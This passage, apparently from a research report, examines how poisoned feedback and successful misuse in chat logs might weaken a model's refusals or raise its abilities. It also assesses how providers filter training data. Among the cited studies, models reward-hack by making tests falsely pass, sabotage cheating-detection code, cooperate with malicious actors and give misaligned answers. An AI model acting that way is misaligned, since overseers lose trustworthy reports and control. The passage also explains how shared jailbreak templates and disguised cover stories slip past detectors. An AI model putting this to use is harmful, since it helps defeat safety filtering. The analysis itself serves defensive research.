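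For preference data, the question is still open. Hillel and colleagues' dilution test supports a fixed number, but *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing collection may need many of them.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Diluting poisoned data with ordinary data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the small open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user named Michael. The lists contained no words, but training on a model's output can pass on its habits even when they aren't visible in the text. The team trained a fresh copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists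 that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

The explanation is fairly intuitive. In the poisoned examples, number lists and the name Michael always appear together, so training can link German to either. The clean examples have number lists without German, which leaves the name as the likely cause. The researchers express this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that the model shows after the trigger is

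$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to change, as if it had also been trained on $a$ examples with only the task and $c$ with only the trigger, none showing the trait.

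With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 50 poisoned examples, $L$ stays at about 3% however much clean data is added.

Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with bad behaviour. They trained the model on examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria, under an instruction to care only about passing. Under that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time. The rate was 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of a training set of the same size. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed near the original model's.

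Chat logs can contain a similar contrast. The model might have refused thousands of plain malware requests in a pool but granted several hundred that used one particular disguise. The refusals could then help the model learn to treat the disguise as the reason to comply. Nobody has shown this with real logs, and the experiments suggest limits. The German effect vanished when the researchers removed the names, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. The researchers tested only two small language models and a small image classifier.

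### What carries over to a large provider

Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test companies' private safeguards. All the attacks on feedback described here used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the researchers put the poison directly into the training set. In practice, a company has to select the poisoned conversations first. If it trains on one in 1,000 rated conversations, a poisoner who wants 100 examples in the training set would have to rate about 100,000. Ten accounts each rating 100 conversations a day would need 100 days, and their activity would look unusual. Someone who poisons public web pages faces a similar hurdle, since *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that the text must survive the developer's filtering.

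Companies may also give users' ratings less influence than these experiments did. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a production chatbot, reports that its developers found models that predict user ratings too easy to exploit to use directly in reinforcement learning. They used the predicted ratings only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers. A poisoner can still influence such a ranking, but other scores can outweigh the poisoned ratings.

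Sanderson and colleagues note that there are no preference labels to poison when a program checks whether code works or a mathematical answer is correct. A poisoner could still supply prompts for that training. In a coding product that learns from accepted edits, they could also keep insecure code and reject secure alternatives, and this behavior would be hard to distinguish from poor judgment about code.

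A larger model isn't necessarily harder to poison. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of model size, and the smallest model Sanderson and colleagues tested was the one that resisted the combined attack with a reward model. Large providers are probably safer than these experiments imply, but the protection comes from how they select, score and combine their data.

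### Coordinated poison and scattered misuse

Each successful episode of ordinary misuse should have less effect than a poisoned example, because a poisoner's examples all train the same behavior, while ordinary misuse has many different aims and is disguised in many different ways. A simple calculation shows how large the difference is.

Suppose each of $n$ examples pushes the model's weights equally hard, but in its own direction. Let $\rho$ measure how similar the directions are on average, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. The length of the combined push is

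$$\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

Together, 200 identical pushes are 200 times as large as a single push, while 200 unrelated ones are only about 14 times as large and are spread over many behaviours. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their dilution result, which is that the poisoned examples reinforce one another, while ordinary feedback mostly pushes in unrelated directions and so doesn't cancel them.

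Chen and colleagues compared optimised prompts with randomly chosen ones that contained the same trigger. With the triggers "USA", "China" and "iPhone", the optimised prompts made answers 24% to 89% more toxic when the trigger was present than when it was absent. Random prompts made them at most 1% more toxic and in two cases less toxic. In one test on a different model, however, random prompts led to more toxic answers to the trigger than optimised ones did. The distinction between random and deliberate corruption also applies to defences. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), earlier methods for making training on stored preferences more robust dealt with random errors, not with labels that an attacker had chosen to flip.

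However, scattered misuse can add up over a large pool, because the episodes all show the model complying with something it should have refused. If this gives them a similarity of only 0.1, the combined push rises from 14 to about 65 units for 200 examples, and from 100 to about 3,200 for 10,000 examples.

But a company's safety training contradicts that common lesson, "comply with forbidden requests", many thousands of times, whereas ordinary feedback about recipes and essays does not contradict a false claim about wags. Hillel and colleagues' success at a dilution of 1 to 100 is therefore weak evidence about whether scattered misuse could wear down refusals. The clean preference data that suppressed Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor is a better comparison, because it was about harmlessness.

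Ordinary misuse most plausibly resembles poisoning when users copy the same jailbreak. If one becomes popular on a forum, thousands of people may paste its wording around different requests. They aren't trying to change the model, but their logs share a phrase that could act as a trigger. In the earlier invented estimate of 35,000 successful misuse episodes, a template used in 1% of them would supply 350 examples. That is more than the 100 that measurably changed Zephyr's choice of headlines, but fewer than the 500 it took to teach Qwen3-8B its German habit. The company would also still have to select those examples for training and reward the answers.

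## Whether the training adds capability or only willingness

A successful misuse episode can affect the model's later behavior if a provider selects it for training and rewards the model's answer, and if the update carries over to other prompts. The model may become more willing to help with such requests, or better at the task itself. The difference matters because further safety training can often restore a lost refusal, while a skill is harder to remove and users can elicit it with any later jailbreak.

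### Four sessions and what each could teach

Four invented sessions could all end with a satisfied user and still teach the next model different things.

In one case, a user tells a cover story to get a phishing email. The model could already write this email, since it differs from an ordinary business email mainly in its purpose. Training on the answer could teach the model to accept this cover story, similar stories or even the request with no cover story, but would teach it almost nothing about writing emails. This case closely resembles Wallace and colleagues' gpt-oss experiment, which removed nearly all refusals without improving general capability.

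Another user wants a program that the model can't write because it lacks some specialist knowledge. The user explains what is missing, points out mistakes and, after twenty messages, has a working program. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model didn't possess this capability when the session began, because the user's messages supplied the missing knowledge. If the company trains the model to produce the final program from the whole conversation, the model mostly learns to follow expert advice. If the company instead trains it to produce the program from the opening request alone, the model has to learn the missing knowledge, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Later users could then get the program without having that knowledge themselves.

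An agent can get outside help from its tools, without an expert. Suppose a coding agent takes on a forbidden task, runs its program, reads the error messages and tries again until a tool reports success. The tool results contain facts about the software that the model could only guess at before. Training on them could teach the model to get those facts right the first time, and could also strengthen its general habit of testing and repairing its work. A tool's report is often better evidence of success than a thumbs-up, which a user may click before finding out that the program doesn't work.

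In the remaining session, a programmer uses the agent to find faults in network software for an employer, which is common and breaks no rules. Training on this work improves a skill that attackers also need, without making the model more willing to help them. Removing every misuse episode from the pool would not prevent this improvement. Training on legitimate work also makes the effect of misuse logs hard to detect from outside. If next year's model writes better malware, the more likely explanation is the far larger quantity of legitimate programming in its training.

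### What a model can learn from its own answers

Most of the answers in an interaction log are a model's own work, which limits what they can teach. Suppose a company trained a model on its own answers without selecting any of them. In the policy-gradient formula, this amounts to giving every answer the same reward, and the average update is then zero. In the earlier two-answer example, the expected pushes from compliance and refusal cancel:

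$$p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0.$$

Anything the model learns, apart from random drift, must therefore come from the choice of which answers to reward or from text that the model didn't write. (The cancellation assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. Real logs usually come from an older model, so imitating them also copies the older model's habits.)

Information theory gives a rough idea of how much each source can add. Learning that something with probability $p$ has happened provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a model gets a task right half the time, learning that a particular attempt succeeded provides one bit. If it gets the task right once in 100 attempts, a success provides 6.6 bits. If an expert user writes a 300-token correction, and the model would have given each token a probability of about one in four, the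 correction provides about two bits per token, or 600 bits in all. Much of this information is just the user's choice of words, but the correction can still carry far more knowledge than a rating can.

Selecting rare successes for training can still make a large practical difference. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, most users will conclude that it can't. But if 5,000 people each try once, about five will succeed, and if a company fine-tunes on those five transcripts, the next model might solve the task for everyone. The old model could already produce the solution, but too rarely for anyone to rely on it.

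An expert's correction affects the weights only if the training method uses it. Ordinary fine-tuning treats the user's messages as part of the prompt and trains the model only on its own replies. Researchers often handle tool results the same way. For example, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, left search results out of the text their agent learned to imitate. In both cases the model learns how to respond to the outside information, but learns the information itself only if it reappears in a reply.

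Some methods transfer the user's knowledge to the model. Tencent's code-completion tool, for example, learned from its users' corrected code. Kleine Buening and colleagues' hindsight method could do the same if the user's next message contains an expert's correction. Ratings seem much less suited to adding knowledge, because the facts that Hillel and colleagues planted rarely appeared in open-ended answers, although the insecure coding habit did appear.

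### One attempt or a hundred

Whether a more reliable model is also a more capable one depends on how many times its users can try. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.4%, because $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006. The table compares this result with those for other success rates.

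| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |

Raising the success rate from 5% to 20% quadruples the chance of success for someone who tries once, but barely changes it for someone who tries 100 times. This kind of training therefore mainly helps users who make few attempts, including people who can't tell a working answer from a broken one and people who fear detection. If each attempt at a forbidden task had a 2% chance of being flagged, for example, a user would have an 87% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 18% in ten. A patient criminal who can test answers automatically gains little beyond lower costs and a lower risk of detection.

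When success is rarer, users who are willing to retry many times benefit from a higher success rate too. Raising the rate per attempt from 0.1% to 1% raises the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from under a tenth to nearly two thirds. The calculation also overstates how much retrying helps, because real attempts aren't independent, and a model that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it every time.

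### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

Researchers have used the same comparison, between one attempt and many, to argue about what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does, where a program checks each answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

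A model that guesses often enough will sometimes get a mathematics answer right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. On one benchmark, the original model had answered 25 such questions correctly, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The researchers concluded that the training made models more likely to use reasoning they already had, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

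If this is right, rewarding successful misuse mostly gives the impatient user what a persistent user could already get. It wouldn't give the model new capabilities. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that after *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, a small model solved more problems than it had before at every number of attempts. The expert who corrects a model for twenty messages is a little like the stronger model, which is why that session worries us more than the phishing email does.

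Other researchers replied with tasks that the original model seemed unable to solve. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, turned an old Flash game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model had seen. On one family of puzzles, a small Qwen model failed every time in 128 attempts. Training with pass-or-fail rewards made no progress because there were no successes to reward. The researchers first tried giving partial credit for each test a program passed, but progress stalled after about 100 training steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then switched back to pass-or-fail rewards. For roughly 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct. The model then suddenly began to solve the puzzles, and eventually solved all of them.

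This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce abilities that were out of practical reach. But it required a carefully staged reward, which no provider would build for a forbidden task. A persistent user might accidentally supply a crude version by reporting that one error has gone and another has appeared, which gives the model partial credit. These comments would have this effect only if a company converted them into rewards.

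A fall in the total number of solvable problems can also hide gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems through training and found that some the model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number stopped being solvable. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. On two difficult benchmarks, increasing training from five to twenty passes over the data raised first-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered success within 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

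When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it solved more problems on difficult benchmarks within 256 attempts than the original model did. With no correct answers to reward, training could only make the wrong ones less likely, which made other answers more likely. Failed episodes in misuse logs can in principle improve a model's ability too, because a user who complains that a malicious program doesn't work also provides information about how to make one that does. But the experiment used mathematics problems and an exact checker, which gives a much better signal than an angry message.

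### At the edge of what a model can do

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers chose tasks that differed in difficulty relative to what their models could already do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled this relative difficulty by training very small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems of two to ten steps. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy but not success within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, also improved their performance on problems of up to 20 steps. Much harder training problems didn't produce the same gains. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from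 the wider literature, that the result depends on how close the original model is to being able to do the task.

A successful misuse episode shows that the deployed model could complete the task at least once. If it needed little help, the task was already within its abilities, and rewarding it should mostly make the model more reliable. Tasks the model completes only occasionally deserve more attention. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts are most useful on such borderline problems and that ordinary training can erase the model's occasional successes on them. The same might happen with forbidden tasks, but a provider would be unwise to rely on it.

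The result also depends on the skills a model has before the training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning built new combinations of skills only when earlier training had taught the separate skills well enough. Otherwise, the model without reinforcement learning matched the trained one within 32 attempts. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) were more sceptical in *Select and Improve*. They trained versions of a small Qwen model that had already learned one or two methods of solving disguised arithmetic problems, and no new method appeared in any run. A model that knew both methods learned which one suited each problem and got at least 95% right, while models that knew only one levelled off at around 50% or 60%.

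This suggests how a single transcript from an expert user could have a larger effect than expected. Training the model to imitate the transcript could teach it a new method, and later reinforcement learning on other tasks could teach it when to use that method. Nobody has tested this with user logs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught the methods with about 2,000 examples, many more than one expert user is likely to provide.

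Part of the dispute is over what counts as a capability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so researchers can show only that a model failed to write a particular program in a certain number of attempts, not that it is unable to. Yue and colleagues concede that with enough attempts even random text would contain the answer. For misuse, the useful question is whether a person could get the help in a realistic number of attempts. A model has gained a new ability for every practical purpose if its success rate rises from one in a million attempts to one in two.

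### Long tasks and tool use

On long tasks, small improvements in reliability at each step can add up to a new ability. If a task has $n$ steps and the model gets each right with probability $s$, it completes the whole task with probability $s^n$. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish a 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts, so a user who tries 100 times will almost certainly fail. If training raises the rate to 95%, the model will finish in 7.7% of attempts, and the same user will almost certainly succeed.

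*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this problem the "Multiplicative Barrier" and argues that models overcome it by getting better at what they can already do. Agents can succeed more often than the formula predicts, since they can notice a failed step and repeat it. Legitimate programming work trains exactly these steps, so a provider could use only harmless sessions to teach its model to complete a long forbidden task that no user had ever completed.

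To test whether reinforcement learning gives agents new abilities, Zhai and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. The harder questions required the agent to use the result of one search to decide on the next. Of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the original had missed in all 64 attempts, and missed one that the original had solved. The researchers call this an expansion of capability. It may well be, but the evidence is weak, because a model that solves a question in 1% of attempts will miss it 64 times in a row more than half the time. On mathematics problems that the training hadn't covered, each model solved three that the other missed, which shows that chance can easily produce differences of this size.

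The comparison with imitation gives firmer evidence. A second agent learned from prepared demonstrations for the same training questions. It gained three of the harder questions but lost seven, and it used far fewer distinct search strategies. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this one didn't, and failed only one that this one solved. Copying successful sessions can evidently make an agent worse at a complicated task. This counts against the simplest version of the worry about forbidden agent sessions, in which a company trains a model on successful transcripts and gets a better attacker. Rewarding the agent when tools confirm that a new attempt succeeded seems more likely to improve it.

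Small gains are hard to interpret even in the latest work. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its success within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as existing ability becoming more reliable, partly because the model's internal representation of arithmetic mistakes hardly changed. But the second increase amounts to three problems out of 128, which is too few to settle whether the model learned anything new, and the earliest version they tested had already had 200 steps of the training.

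### How far skills carry over

For the legitimate network session, the effect on misuse depends on whether a skill learned in one kind of work carries over to another. The experiments suggest it often does when the tasks have parts in common, but seldom does when the new task needs a different approach. Sun and colleagues trained models to write simulations of bouncing balls. The models could then solve harder versions and some new combinations of familiar difficulties, but not problems that needed a different kind of solution.

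The order in which a model learns skills and their combinations also seems to matter. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills usually failed at problems that required combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also helped with the individual skills. Real programming sessions are combined tasks in which a developer reads code, runs it, interprets an error and fixes it. Logs of these sessions may therefore be better than isolated exercises for training the individual skills needed for misuse.

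How well a skill transfers to a new subject depends on what the model already knows about that subject. When Zhang and colleagues moved arithmetic problems into an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning extended the skill to it only if the model had seen simple examples of that setting in its original training. Having 0.1% of the training data consist of such examples was too little, but 1% was enough even for 20-step problems. These percentages come from tiny models in an artificial environment and don't apply to real ones. The principle is still plausible, and it implies that practice at ordinary debugging should help with malicious code much more than with a dangerous subject the model has read almost nothing about.

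### How far weaker refusals spread

In experiments, willingness spreads more easily than ability, but none of these experiments used logs of real users misusing a chatbot. The closest evidence from real users is the lower safety score in Meta's test with heart reactions, which doesn't separate willingness from ability.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that training on ten harmful examples was enough to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. Harmless, widely used datasets also weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent. A provider could therefore make its next model more compliant with harmful requests even by training on logs that contain no misuse. But the experiment imitated a customer adapting a finished model, whereas a provider can mix safety examples into the same training and test the result before release.

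In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models to show that a little training can unlock more than its examples cover. Demonstrations from one recognisable group of problems restored performance on other groups, and training on one task sometimes restored abilities locked with a different password. Training on a weaker model's answers made the locked model better than the weaker model, though not as good as it was with the password. By analogy, logs of clumsy misuse could unlock better help than the logs contain. The analogy is weakest for abilities that a provider has kept out of its model altogether, because there is nothing hidden to recover.

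Narrow training can also change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a set of open-ended questions that were not about programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

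The classroom result matters for disguised misuse because a model that accepts a false story about a security test is, as far as the conversation shows, helping a professional. Training on that session might make the model more trusting of such stories without making it generally malicious. Training on an openly criminal request that the model granted seems more likely to make it generally malicious, though a safety grader is also more likely to catch such a request. Betley and colleagues trained another model simply to comply with harmful requests. It accepted many more of them than the insecure-code model did, but was less likely to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Weaker refusals and general misalignment are therefore different effects, and a test for one can miss the other.

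*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a similar spread in a setting much closer to commercial training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. "Production" in the title refers to these tasks, not to conversations with users. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways. It cooperated with malicious actors in tests, and when asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

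As in the classroom experiment, the context of the behaviour changed what the model learned from it. When the training prompt permitted cheating, the model kept cheating but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. This suggests that a flawed reward need not corrupt the rest of a model's behaviour, which offers some hope for coding agents that learn from users' reactions. Ordinary safety training was less successful, because the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A provider that tested only its chat answers would have thought the problem was solved.

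## What filters catch and what they miss

A provider can avoid much of this if it finds the successful misuse in its logs before training. It then has four main options:

1. Drop the session, so that the next model never trains on it.
2. Keep only the user's prompt, have the new model answer it afresh and grade the new answer.
3. Keep the old answer but label it as bad, so that training makes such answers less likely.
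4. Use the session to train a misuse detector, or write a refusal to the user's prompt and train the new model to imitate it.

Dropping the session is simplest, but the next model then learns nothing about the disguise that worked. In live training, dropping can also backfire. Cursor was discarding broken tool calls, and its model learned to make them. Keeping only the prompt is safe if the grader recognizes the disguise, but otherwise the new model may be rewarded for giving the same forbidden help. Labelling the answer as bad makes more use of the log, because it identifies exactly what the model should have avoided, but a false alarm then trains the model to refuse an honest user. Training on a written refusal directly strengthens the new model's own refusals, which training a detector does not change.

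A provider can choose among these options only for misuse it has detected. In the hypothetical malware case, the misuse goes undetected, so the conversation and its thumbs-up rating go into ordinary training.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say

In its training summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it filters training data to reduce personal information, and it mentions no other filter in the section on user data. In a separate section, it says its measures against content that is illegal under EU law may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. These tools suit child abuse images much better than phishing emails, which can read like ordinary business letters and whose text may well be legal until someone sends it. OpenAI also says it filtered its text and its web data "for quality and safety", but it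 doesn't define safety or say whether this filter covers ChatGPT conversations.

OpenAI was more specific in 2023, when it released GPT-4 and described an extra safety reward used in training. A classifier following written rules rewarded GPT-4 for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for answering acceptable ones, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. OpenAI took the prompts from several sources, including labelled data from real use, people it had asked to attack the model, and other models. This is the option of keeping only the prompt. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, although it had changed a great deal else between the two models. GPT-4 is obsolete and its training is a poor guide to OpenAI's current practice, but it shows that a provider can use harmful prompts from its logs for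 safety training.

In the "Gathering and filtering training material" passage of its policy for people without accounts, Anthropic explains that it collects diverse content, some of which contains personal information, but describes no filter for misuse.

Anthropic's other documents are just as brief. In the training summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it removes illegal content through "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". In the model's system card, it lists "deduplication and classification" among its data-cleaning methods but doesn't say what the classifiers look for. The newest card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, probably adds little, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between its training section and those in earlier cards.

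Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's detectors as Claude models that are either prompted or "specially fine-tuned" to recognise particular breaches of its rules. Several can monitor the same conversation at once. The company doesn't say what it fine-tuned them on, but flagged conversations are an obvious candidate because, according to its Privacy Center, the Safeguards team may train its models on them.

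The best evidence that Anthropic also screens training data for bad behaviour is a paper by its own researchers. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that searches training data for content that could make a model misaligned. The paper describes the monitor as similar to those Anthropic relies on in production, and as one of several defences. Such a monitor might well catch a conversation in which Claude openly helps a criminal. It's less clear that it would catch one in which Claude helps somebody who claims to be testing a company's security, because nothing Claude does there looks misaligned.

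In these documents, neither company says what it does with successful misuse when it assembles data for general training. They may remove every episode they find, use each one to teach refusals, or look only for flagged conversations and leave the rest alone. Their silence doesn't imply carelessness, since a detailed account would help people get around the filters and the EU's template doesn't require one. But outsiders can't tell which option either company has chosen, or whether it looks for misuse in unflagged conversations at all.

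### Checking the model as well as the data

Providers can also look for the problem by reviewing training episodes. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran an automated review of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of reinforcement learning, looking for reward hacking and unexpected actions. An older Claude model summarised the transcripts and picked out recurring or unusual behaviour, various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a human checked the noteworthy claims. The clearest problem they found was that the model stated answers with more confidence than its reasoning supported. The system card doesn't list help with misuse among the patterns, but this is only mildly reassuring because help with a successfully disguised request would look like ordinary work in a summary.

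Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in about 3,200 simulated investigations, in which another model set up a scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison. One score measured whether a model accepts claims of authority or permission that it can't verify, which resemble the disguise in the invented case. If misuse logs had badly weakened Opus 5's refusals in general, this test should have shown it. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed, because nobody trained a second Opus 5 without user data for comparison. The test would also miss a weakness to one cover story unless the investigating model tried it.

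### The 250 sessions that remain

A filter reduces the amount of misuse in a training pool and changes what kind of misuse is left. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 sessions, and 5,000 of them (0.5%) are successful misuse. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. Dropping every flagged session removes 4,750 misuse sessions and 9,950 harmless ones, and leaves 250 misuse sessions in the pool.

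This is a very good filter by the usual measures. It cuts misuse from one session in 200 to about one in 4,000, and the provider loses only 1% of its harmless data. But the 250 misuse sessions that remain are the ones the detector classified as legitimate. Suppose that 4,500 of the original misuse sessions were plain requests and 500 were well disguised, and that the detector caught 99% of the plain ones but only 59% of the disguised ones, which is still 95% overall. The remaining sessions would then be 45 plain and 205 disguised, so filtering would raise the disguised share of misuse from 10% to 82%.

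A provider can make the detector stricter, at a price. The other two settings in this table are also invented.

| Misuse caught | False alarms among harmless sessions | Misuse sessions left | Harmless sessions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 995 |
| 95% | 1% | 250 | 9,950 |
| 99% | 10% | 50 | 99,500 |

The harmless sessions that a filter removes come disproportionately from security staff, nurses, novelists and other people whose honest work looks like misuse. Without these sessions, the next model is trained on fewer examples of helping such people and may refuse them more often. OpenAI addressed the same danger in GPT-4 by rewarding the model for answering acceptable prompts.

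False alarms matter much more if the provider labels flagged answers as bad than if it drops them. In the example, the detector flags 14,700 sessions, of which 9,950 are harmless. About two thirds of the "bad" labels would then be wrong, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of harmless sessions. If misuse were ten times rarer, as serious technical misuse may be, more than 95% of the labels would be wrong. A provider that wants to train against bad answers therefore needs a second, more careful check of the flagged sessions. Dropping a harmless session does little damage, so the provider can drop sessions on weak suspicion but should label answers as bad only on strong evidence.

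Adding a second detector helps less if it misses many of the same sessions as the first. Detectors from one company probably do, because they learned from similar examples. If the second detector caught only a fifth of the 250 sessions the first had missed, 200 would remain. If it also caught 95% and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, only 12 or 13 would remain.

The provider may also not know that its detector catches 95%. It has to test the detector on known misuse, most of which some detector has already caught. Training the detector on flagged conversations has the same weakness, because it mainly learns to recognise more of what it already catches. Checking a random sample would be less biased but very inefficient. Someone who read 10,000 of the remaining sessions would come across two or three of the 250, and might not recognise them. Reports from victims, police investigations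 and hired attackers are likely to reveal more of the disguises that get past the detector.

Whether 250 sessions are enough to matter depends on how similar they are and how many of them the provider trains on. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a trigger, but those documents all trained the same behavior, while the sessions here would contain many different requests and cover stories. A provider also trains on only some of the sessions in its pool. If it picked one in 100 at random, it would pick two or three of the 250. It could pick many more if it chose sessions that seemed to have gone well, because when a disguise fools both the model and the detector, the result is usually a long, cooperative conversation with a satisfied user.

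### Learning from helpful and hostile users

In *Learning from Data in the Mixed Adversarial Non-Adversarial Case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta wanted a chatbot to learn the difference between safe and toxic language from its users, some of whom were trolls giving deliberately bad feedback. They compared methods for detecting suspicious examples with methods for detecting suspicious users. Judging users by everything they had contributed worked best across a variety of settings, and the results were similar in real conversations from a deployed chatbot.

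The advantage comes from combining weak evidence. Say that an honest user disagrees with the general verdict on 10% of examples and a troll disagrees on 60%. A single disagreement is six times as likely to come from a troll, which isn't much to go on when most users are honest. If someone disagrees on six examples out of ten, the pattern is

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.1}\right)^6 \left(\frac{0.4}{0.9}\right)^4 \approx 1{,}800$$

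times as likely to come from a troll.

Meta then applied such techniques to a whole chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, which it described in 2023. The chatbot learned from the public's conversations with its predecessor, BlenderBot 3, and from their feedback. Some users had tried to trick BlenderBot 3 into saying something offensive, so the researchers trained the new version to learn from the helpful users while discounting the hostile ones. People preferred it to BlenderBot 3 in conversation, and it gave safer answers in difficult situations. So a provider can train on logs that contain plenty of hostile behaviour and end up with a safer model.

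Both projects dealt mainly with toxic language, which is usually visible in the text, and with trolls, whose feedback contradicts everyone else's. Someone who uses a chatbot for fraud has no reason to give odd feedback. They rate a good recipe as good and a convincing phishing email as convincing, so a method for detecting unreliable raters would classify them as reliable.

### Data that looks harmless

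A filter that reads text can also miss examples with no visible fault, because what an example says and what a model learns from it can differ. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, measures the second more directly. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared a model's activations when it showed a trait, such as sycophancy, with its activations when it didn't. The average difference gives a direction, $\hat v$, that corresponds to the trait. They then scored a training set $D$ by

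$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]\cdot \hat v.$$

Here $y$ is the answer in the training set, $y'$ is the model's own answer to the same prompt $x$, and $a$ is the model's average activations over an answer. A high score means that the training answers lie further along the trait's direction than the model's own answers, so training on them should shift the model in that direction.

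The researchers tried this on real chat data, including LMSYS-Chat-1M. They fine-tuned small models on the conversations that scored highest for evil, sycophancy or hallucination. These models showed more of the trait than models trained on randomly chosen conversations. This was still true when another language model first removed the examples that visibly displayed the trait. Surprisingly, romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions scored high for hallucination.

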